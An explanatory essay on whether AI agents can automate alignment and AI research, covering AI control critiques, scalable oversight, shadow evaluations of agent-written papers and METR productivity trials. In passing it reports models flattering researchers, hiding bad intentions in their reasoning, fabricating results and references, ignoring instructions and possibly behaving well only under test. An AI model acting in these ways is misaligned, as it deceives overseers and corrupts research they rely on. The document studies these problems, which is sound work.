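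### Research that nobody can safely try out

John Wentworth had described a similar failure the year before, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming. Wentworth thinks it addresses a fairly small part of the danger, because he expects the worst harm to come from superintelligence, after an earlier and weaker AI has failed to work out how to align it. In his story, a company asks that earlier AI for a solution and gets "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. The company cannot test the solution by building a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and its alignment team, which has only worked on weaker systems, does not see what is wrong. The company concludes that it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

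Wentworth adds several variations. The AI may flatter the team by finding clever arguments for ideas its members already like. Someone may ask it to attack its own proposal and get a reply that satisfies these particular researchers, since satisfying them is easier than solving the problem. Or someone may correctly establish that the AI is not scheming, which leaves open whether its solution works. He estimates, without giving a figure, that this is the median path to disaster.

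An alignment researcher who tried to use language models for mathematics gave some support to this view in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). Claude 3.5 was the first model whose false proofs fooled him for a while, and those from OpenAI's o1 were even harder to catch. He concluded that the models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct. This evidence is now old, and Knuth's experience with GPT-5.4 Pro points the other way. But proofs are easier to check than alignment work, because when this researcher doubts a proof, he can ask for a version that a computer can check and count it as a failure if the model can't supply one.

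One reader of that essay raised the good objection that an AI that produces slop about safety should also produce slop about how to build more powerful AI, so the company would never reach superintelligence. The researcher replied that people can quickly test whether an idea makes a model better in the short term. They throw away the ideas that fail, so it does little harm if most are bad. But ideas whose faults appear only much later get through.

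Charlie Griffin's note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) turns this difference into a general argument. Griffin, who also contributed to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, wrote it for the AI Security Institute's alignment team. He starts from a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it very directly, but if the drug fails, the patient may already be dead. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects on patients.

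Developers could train an AI to make money by moving in small steps from safe practice to the real task. They could train it to increase the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a company. The financial and legal risks grow with each step, but even at the last one an irresponsible developer can try, fail and try again. Research on making models more capable works in much the same way. It is hard to judge an idea by looking at it, but developers can eventually see whether it raises benchmark scores.

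Griffin doubts that alignment has steps like these. The most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the resulting catastrophe. There are safer substitutes, such as whether research looks good to human evaluators, but he thinks optimising for that would be unwise. If there is no useful test between these, people could fail to automate alignment research in time even if alignment is solvable in principle.

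Griffin thinks that whether anything lies in between depends on how much experiments on today's models reveal about superhuman ones, and on how suddenly models improve. A reader of his note answered that progress so far has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, each model is a reasonable test of the methods meant for its successor. Anthropic got this kind of warning when one of its agents' best ideas failed on Claude Sonnet 4, and the failure did little harm. This testing stops working if a model behaves well during tests for reasons that no longer hold afterwards, and people can't be sure beforehand which release that will be.

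### Work that experiments can settle

Carlsmith is optimistic because much alignment research does get useful feedback. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, people mainly ask whether a number went up, as in much work on making AI more capable. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask vaguer questions about whether an experiment was well done or a hypothesis fits the data, but they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue.

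Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can check it, not on how much thought it took. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check its predictions and mathematics.

Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science. His examples include a study in which models trained to write insecure code became misaligned much more broadly, and another in which a model penalised for stating bad intentions in its reasoning kept cheating but hid those intentions. Researchers can repeat such experiments, vary them and test rival explanations. They have an easier time than most biologists because they can examine a model's behaviour and internal workings in as much detail as they like, at the speed of a computer. Carlsmith therefore expects automating this work to be about as hard as automating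 biology or physics.

Conceptual alignment research includes identifying new threats, working out overall strategy, and criticising methods that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith is much less confident about this work because people have a poor record of settling such questions. He observes that philosophers agree fairly well on which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, but he doesn't find that reassuring enough.

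He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI help those people catch them.

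Carlsmith counts the safety case for a first automated researcher as partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His distinction therefore answers the worry about unseen errors for most of the studies that go into an overall safety assessment, but not for the assessment itself. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this work without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues don't share his optimism, because they think people already combine such evidence badly, with or without agents.

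Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that companies have good commercial reasons to fix flattery and gamed scores, which get in the way of every kind of skilled work. But he points out that a company might first automate the work that is easy to score, and turn to harder sciences only after its models have become much more powerful and more likely to scheme. The fixes would then come too late for alignment.

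### The same flaws in human research

Human alignment researchers cannot test their work on a superintelligence either, as a reader pointed out to Griffin. Bowkis and colleagues accept this. They say that human research contains undetected errors and that an assessment written entirely by people could be badly wrong, but they add that agents will probably make the problem worse.

Carlsmith finds a gap in Leike's argument that human research would be stuck too if people could not recognise good work. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get the right answer rather than to please the paper's readers. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

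A less comfortable reply is that people don't need AI to mislead themselves. The reader who objected to *Anti-Slop Interventions?* also wrote that some people already believe, wrongly in his view, that they have solved alignment, and that "human-level slop was enough" to convince them. If so, better AI research assistants would remove only one source of false confidence. Keeping agents out of the research would leave the others in place and slow the work.

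### Two remedies and the doubts about them

Bowkis and colleagues want agents to do the hard fuzzy tasks well, but they reject the simplest method, training agents on human marks for those tasks, because the marks are flawed and training on them produces the hidden errors described above. That leaves two approaches.

One is generalisation, where developers train an agent on an easier task that people can mark reliably, and rely on the skill carrying over. To get an agent that can design an experiment showing whether a model is honest, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look alike, and an agent that predicts well may have learned a good deal about why models behave as they do. But the training teaches it only about behaviour on those tests. If the tests do not measure honesty, the agent has learned to predict the wrong thing, and the developers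 can't find this out by marking its experiments, because they were unable to mark such experiments to begin with.

Some people expect broad training on tasks with checkable answers to carry over to fuzzy tasks without special effort. The paper cites an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for this idea. Models already write well, and writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognise good writing, so developers had reliable grades to train on. The same doubt applies to Clymer's plan, since somebody has to know that careful reasoning about student loans carries over to judging a safety case. A good theory of how models generalise could provide that knowledge.

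The other approach is scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people judge work beyond their unaided ability. Modest versions choose and train the judges better, or make agents point out the decisions on which a result depends. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these will be enough. More ambitious versions break a hard question into parts that people can judge. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until the dispute comes down to a single step, which a person decides. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and one of them is among those raising doubts about it here.

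The paper gives two reasons to doubt that breaking up the question will help. First, some of the parts will still be fuzzy. One might ask how far an experiment on a model trained to misbehave bears on the next real model, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Second, the method helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody yet knows whether that is true for this kind of research. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a large crowd of ordinary online workers could judge a new result in string theory, no matter how finely the question was divided or how many AI debates the workers heard.

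The parts also have to be recombined. Debate assumes that the argument is a chain of deductions, so the conclusion holds if every step does. But in a safety assessment each part yields a probability, and these probabilities are linked in the way the ten tests were. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method combines them satisfactorily.

They suggest several experiments. In one, agents would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and developers could score these by how well a separate agent predicts the original conclusions from the new studies alone. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer links to track. In another, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use its own agents to try to find them. This would give a direct count of the errors reviewers miss.

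Most of these tests need a hard problem with a known answer. Researchers could use work that experts can judge and beginners can't, or recent discoveries missing from an agent's training data. The results would show how far help can raise a beginner towards an expert's level. But because someone already understands the answer in both cases, developers would still have to extrapolate to questions that no expert can judge.

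## The view that agents still lack the judgement to work without direction

Leike and Bowkis disagree about whether people can judge agents' research, but both expect agents to be able to do the research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that today's agents can. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but that success in much AI research is not easy to check. A researcher has to pick a hypothesis worth testing, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach has failed. Often nobody can score these judgements. If agents make them badly, people will have to keep directing the research, however quickly agents carry it out.

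Narayanan and Kapoor also think that speeding up the checkable part may help less than it seems. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the job that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If agents do 70% of a project 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.007), or about 3.3. Even infinitely fast agents would barely improve on that.

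The 70% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real share. Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick progress on tasks with easily measured results, such as making models cheaper to run. They doubt that companies could improve AI broadly this way, but they treat it as an open question.

### Two unpublished papers and six days

In most tests of agents as researchers, the agents try to raise a score, as they did in Anthropic's experiments. The main alternative is to submit papers written by agents to a conference without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Leike took some comfort from how often two NeurIPS committees agree about the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, draw a gloomier conclusion from this kind of comparison, because a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer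 can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues devised a different kind of test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

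They used two papers from that year's NeurIPS submissions. The first, from a group that included David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether researchers can describe a chatbot's personality as a position in a space of traits and move it around that space by changing the model's weights. The second, from a group that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to build an alarm that, without access to the right answers, goes off when the model becomes less accurate on new data but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The two groups wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

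Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. The agent had $3,000 for model fees, separate credits for graphics processors, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. It could check at any time how much money, computing and time it had left. It could also start other agents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

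The team stepped in three times. They worked around a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite. They also extended the five-day deadline by a day, because the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject, along with a list of what they would do with more time.

The personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper got a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Africa called the experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after the fact. Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found them useless, and concluded that no such signal could work.

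The agents were much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 study collaborators who answered the question predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix. Neither agent did, apart from the OpenClaw bug. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in one finding, that training a model to imitate only the style of a misaligned model did not make it misaligned more broadly.

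### What a manager would make of the failures

The team then spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to find out what went wrong between those reasonable first ideas and the rejected papers.

Both agents dropped good ideas after testing them on poor data. They began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small, hand-picked or artificial dataset, and moved to a less ambitious one when it failed. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it got some basic positive results from the first method, settled on it after five hours and ignored the other two. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours.

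Any manager of junior researchers will have seen them trust tests that are too small. If a test would detect a real effect only three times in ten, a researcher who trusts it will throw away seven in ten good ideas. The usual advice is to ask, before running a test, whether a failure would mean anything. After pilot runs showed that agents stopped exploring too early, one team required a minimum amount of exploration, but the agents still stopped early.

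The agents backtracked on details, and the TabPFN agent caught a statistical error when one result seemed to overturn its conclusion. But neither agent abandoned its overall approach after the first day, although each could have handed the question to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The study may have encouraged this persistence a little, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Junior researchers also cling to failing projects, and telling them to stop is one of the more useful things a supervisor does.

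The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but dull. Their own AI reviewer never accepted the paper in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all alike. A student who answers a serious criticism from a referee by adding a paragraph on limitations makes the same mistake, and a supervisor can correct it by pointing to the one comment that matters. Nobody tried this here, because the experiment was meant to leave the agents to themselves. It might have helped, given that Claude fixed Schwartz's central formula after two sentences from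 him.

Kirgis and colleagues infer that agents may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could train agents against AI reviewers, and the failures might shrink quickly. But both of the papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Also, Bowkis and colleagues think hidden errors arise from training agents to win a reviewer's approval.

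A manager would be more puzzled that the agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, since junior researchers usually run out of time. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who cannot revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

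Finally, the agents ignored explicit instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have got them rejected at NeurIPS without review. Each agent had received a paid review, but only one used it. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on but later disregarded them. The likely cause is limited context rather than the carelessness a manager might suspect in a person. An agent can keep only so much text in view, so on a long project the harness condenses the earlier material, and instructions can get lost. Stappers similarly had to keep reminding Claude to write its notes. Reminders and a written checklist would probably help more than a talk about standards.

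Supervisors can't count on an agent to learn from its last project, and this matters more than any single failure. Managers put up with junior researchers' mistakes partly because junior researchers learn. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, with a notepad for recording lessons, and did not improve. A supervisor can still write better instructions or wait for a better model.

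The agents behaved honestly by the standards of such experiments. The team looked for fabricated or misleading results and found none in the final papers. Helper agents reported something false five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Half of the collaborators had expected an agent to fabricate or hallucinate results.

### The objections to the study

Two papers are a very small sample. Two pilots and one later check bring the total to five runs, but the pilot papers were so poor that the team did not send them to the graders. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say it comes with the method, because each paper takes days of an expert's time. They add that the same failures appeared in every run. They also chose papers at the level of a top conference, and agents might do better on more incremental questions.

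There was no human comparison either. Few junior researchers could get a paper into NeurIPS after six days on a question that took the original researchers months, so the grades do not show that agents are worse than beginners. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they gave the agents only one question from each paper, that the papers' authors had estimated the computing it would need, and that the graders complained about poor choices rather than too few experiments. The unspent budgets support this reply, because agents that did not use the time they had would probably not have done better with more.

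The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have biased them. Africa added a side comment, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper had missed the point of his own. That comment may reflect such a bias. Nguyen's main complaint, that four failed attempts do not prove a thing is impossible, is less open to this doubt because it holds whoever makes it. The team has released the reviews, and the materials from the one original paper that is now public, so others can judge for themselves.

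A reader of the newsletter pointed out that the study tested a model and a harness together. Keeping track of time, goals and notes over several days may depend as much on the harness as on the model. Two-thirds of the collaborators had also said beforehand that a better harness might rescue a failed run. To check, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but its experiments were also too small, it contributed nothing new, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up after the pilots, and it made sweeping changes based on a single run.

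This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because the team put much less work into the Codex version. In a later essay, *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledge that it is hard to tell which part of an agent makes it perform better or worse. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

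Some of the team also say they had a reputation to defend. They had argued that AI systems were unlikely to improve themselves into runaway superintelligence any time soon, and Kapoor had written in a research statement that expectations of autonomous AI research were out of line with what the systems could do. The team recruited collaborators with other views, recorded predictions in advance and reported disagreements, such as whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into a belief. They would like their opponents to join the core team for future studies, which would help because people who expect agents to lack judgement may easily find evidence of it in a hundred hours of logs.

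They plan a larger round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until then, their results describe models from the middle of 2026.

### Other papers by agents

The best-known success came from the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had picked the most promising outputs at every stage, though they did not edit the papers. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

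Reading only the paper can also mislead a reviewer. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. An AI tool that read only the finished papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to ICLR. But the tool barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones, giving them 5.59 and 5.34, while human reviewers had scored them 1.5 points apart.

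The scores fell when AI reviewers could also see the code and logs. The researchers then checked every paper against its files.

| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Papers whose results did not match the files | Papers with made-up references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 77% | 72% |

Codex was the most honest, but many of its papers were small pilot studies that could not have shown much. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. The agent whose papers looked best was not the most reliable, which matters to a supervisor who reads only the final write-up. Kirgis and colleagues used newer models, and their agents cheated less, so honesty may have improved faster than judgement, but the set-ups differ too much to be sure.

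Newer tests still show agents doing correct but unexciting work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) covers five papers on questions an agent chose. Two AI models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, each reviewed every paper twice. Gemini put all five at workshop level, and Muse's reviews were harsher. Both models rated correctness well above novelty and clarity, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the experiment's design. No person graded the papers, so this is weaker evidence than the shadow evaluations.

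When an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea or poor execution. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a set of test problems for agents, separates the two causes by having a published paper's author supply a follow-up direction that nobody has pursued. The author also sets the grading criteria. This partly answers the complaint about the shadow evaluations, whose graders had no such fixed criteria.

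### What the companies report about their own delegation

The companies that build agents report delegating a lot of work to them. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure shows who wrote the code, not who decided what to build. Hashimoto's agent wrote much of his update notice, but he planned it, restructured it and threw part of it away. Anthropic also found that human code review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

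Anthropic's second measure is more relevant to whether agents need direction. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" refers to work at a level Anthropic calls AL4, which Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

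The most direct challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from Anthropic, which compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one the person had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, so models may already pick the next step better than the people they work with. But the agents in the shadow evaluations also handled many single steps well, and they still failed at deciding when to give up on a whole approach. Anthropic itself says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. It also reports a 76% success rate on its hardest open-ended tasks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged whether sessions of this kind had succeeded.

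OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By that it means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months earlier, Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

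According to OpenAI figures reported in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. That share is hard to interpret, because an intervention could be a quick approval or a rescue, and it leaves out tasks that failed even with help. High-level planning made up only a small part of the agents' work. Agents did about 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours a person worked. OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its researchers had much more computing power by then. Gear Live (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that such figures are easy to measure and hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them.

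All these numbers come from companies that sell the agents. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI therefore distinguishes a researcher from an intern by roughly the same abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor think agents lack, and it expects to get from one to the other in about eighteen months. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date, but say they will repeat the shadow evaluations regularly to see how fast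 the weaknesses disappear.

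## Whether agents save time once supervision is counted

If judging research takes far less effort than doing it, as Leike argues, then people who hand work to agents should save time even after writing the instructions, checking the result and fixing mistakes. The companies' figures for code written and tasks completed do not show whether this happens, because they leave out most of the supervisor's time.

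Suppose a person could do a task alone in time T. With an agent, the person spends time i on instructions and time c on checking, and the result is good enough to keep with probability q. If it isn't, the person does the task by hand. On average, the agent saves time only if

q × T > i + c

Suppose a task needs 5 minutes of instruction and 10 minutes of checking, and the supervisor does it alone if the agent fails. Someone who would need an hour alone saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than a quarter of the time. An expert who would need 20 minutes saves time only if the agent succeeds more than three-quarters of the time. The same tool could therefore help a beginner and slow down an expert. This calculation is simplified, because real supervisors usually repair a bad result or ask again, and they can do other work while the agent runs.

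### Early trials of code completion

The first experiments tested tools that complete code as a programmer types, rather than agents. In a 2023 paper, GitHub's own researchers reported timing 95 developers as they wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot, one such tool, finished 55.8% faster than the rest. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, this two-hour exercise produced the most repeated productivity figure in the works it covers.

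In 2024, economists reported on field experiments that randomly gave some of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American firm access to Copilot. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports lower figures for two of the firms, with weekly pull requests rising by 12.9 to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5 to 8.7% at Accenture. Less experienced developers gained most in both the GitHub and the field experiments. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable gain in the field experiments.

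Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out a weakness in each design. The web server was a basic exercise that probably resembled much of the model's training data. The field experiments used real work but counted finished tasks, and developers can raise that count by splitting one job into several smaller pull requests.

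### Sixteen developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had each worked on a large open-source project, for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, in pieces of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

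On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. In both cases, they finished the task to the project's usual standard, which normally meant that another developer reviewed it, and then reported how long they had spent, including any changes after review. The reported time included prompting, waiting, checking and repairing, but not the reviewers' time.

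The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

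The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their work actually took about 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers one of 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated reasonably well with how long the tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about the difference AI made.

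### Where the extra time went

The researchers labelled the developers' activities in screen recordings, using 84 of the 143 hours after discarding faulty recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it, which would come to about 15 minutes on a 119-minute job. Prompting and periods with no activity on the screen also took more time. The time developers saved on writing and reading code was less than the time these activities added.

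The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes the AI generated, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The inequality above predicts this, because an expert has a small T. But Becker and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to say much about particular kinds of task. They examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five: the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, its lack of information about unwritten conventions, and the developers' overoptimism about it.

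Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

One participant, Domenic Denicola, is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a program that imitates much of a web browser. He did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI, and wrote about it on his website, domenic.me. Investigating a slow test took him more than four hours with AI, although he had estimated 30 minutes. Writing a large batch of tests took four hours and 20 minutes instead of one hour. He wondered whether he had been unlucky. But some of his estimates for tasks without AI were also far off, in both directions, and he decided to trust the averages.

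He spent much of his time supervising the agent. It didn't follow the project's conventions, despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, so he had to keep checking its tests and rewriting his prompt. Once the prompt was good enough, the agent would write three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he would have to start a new session. When he asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to implement part of a web standard, it kept adding a constant that the standard does not contain.

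Denicola found the repetitive jobs more fun with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he does not think they went faster. That may explain part of the gap between what the developers believed and what happened, since people can easily mistake less effort or less boredom for less time.

He also thought pairing with one agent on one task was the wrong way to use agents. He would now write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, run nine agents at once and review their work in turn. If one got stuck for half an hour, he would lose no time. Running agents in parallel removes the waiting but not the checking, so it helps most on tasks where c is small.

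### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new ones, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

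Both intervals include zero effect, so neither result would establish a time saving even if the trial had gone perfectly. METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mostly because of which developers and tasks had dropped out. METR says which way the first two problems in the table push the result, but the directions given for the others are inferences from how the trial worked.

| What happened | Effect on the measured time saving |
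|---|---|
| More developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI | Too small: the people who expect most from AI are missing |
| Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI | Too small: the tasks on which AI helps most are missing |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small: lower pay makes both kinds of refusal likelier |
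| Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin barred AI, and one finished none of them | Probably too small: the slowest tasks drop out of the comparison group |
| Developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to report their hours | Unclear: it depends on how they divided the overlapping time |
| Code quality, documentation and tests differed with and without AI | Unclear: developers may have used the time saved to do a better job, or saved time by doing a worse one |
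| Some developers chose tasks that suited agents | The time saved may overstate the value gained |

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. One developer admitted avoiding jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. If a developer has eight two-hour jobs on which AI makes no difference and two jobs that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, the whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 with it. If the developer submits only the first eight jobs, the trial shows no saving.

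METR notes that the refusals involved only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, although the missing developers may be the ones who matter most. It concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the newer models are causing "material acceleration".

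The cautious version is easier to defend. METR bases its belief partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed that participants can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. The participants' refusal to work without AI is stronger evidence, because it cost them money. But it shows only that they wanted the tools, and Denicola's account shows that someone can enjoy working with an agent that does not save time.

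### Estimates without a control group

METR then tried to estimate the saving without asking anyone to give up AI. In one study, METR analysed 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

For the numerator, a language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts by hand. For the denominator, the study counted the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

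That way of counting leaves out some supervision. Careful checking often means reading an agent's code without typing, and half an hour of that adds nothing to the denominator. When METR compared the model's estimates with the staff's on 34 samples, the model's were mostly higher. The factor also covers only work that people chose to give to Claude Code. If a researcher codes four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, the gain over the whole day is 2.5 times.

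METR therefore treats the factor as a soft upper limit. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents, averaging more than two main sessions open at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may multiply what a person can do, but the extra agents may also have been doing things that nobody needed much.

Time saved per task overstates the gain from agents when people use them for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one METR employee, about half of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI came from pull requests that the person would not have made without it. Suppose an agent takes one hour to build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. If the dashboard was worth at most an hour of the researcher's effort, the researcher gained very little, even though the task went ten times faster. METR (2026) works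 through a similar case for the whole economy. If Claude cuts the time for the tasks people give it by 80%, one standard economic assumption implies that output rises by only about 17%, and METR suspects that even this is too high.

METR therefore asked about value as well as speed in a survey it ran between February and April 2026 and published in May. The 349 respondents were technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

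March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's first trial, in which experienced developers lost time with AI but believed they were saving it. The survey respondents were different people and may have done work that suited AI better. But they remembered a gain in that month, and the trial's results contradicted that kind of belief.

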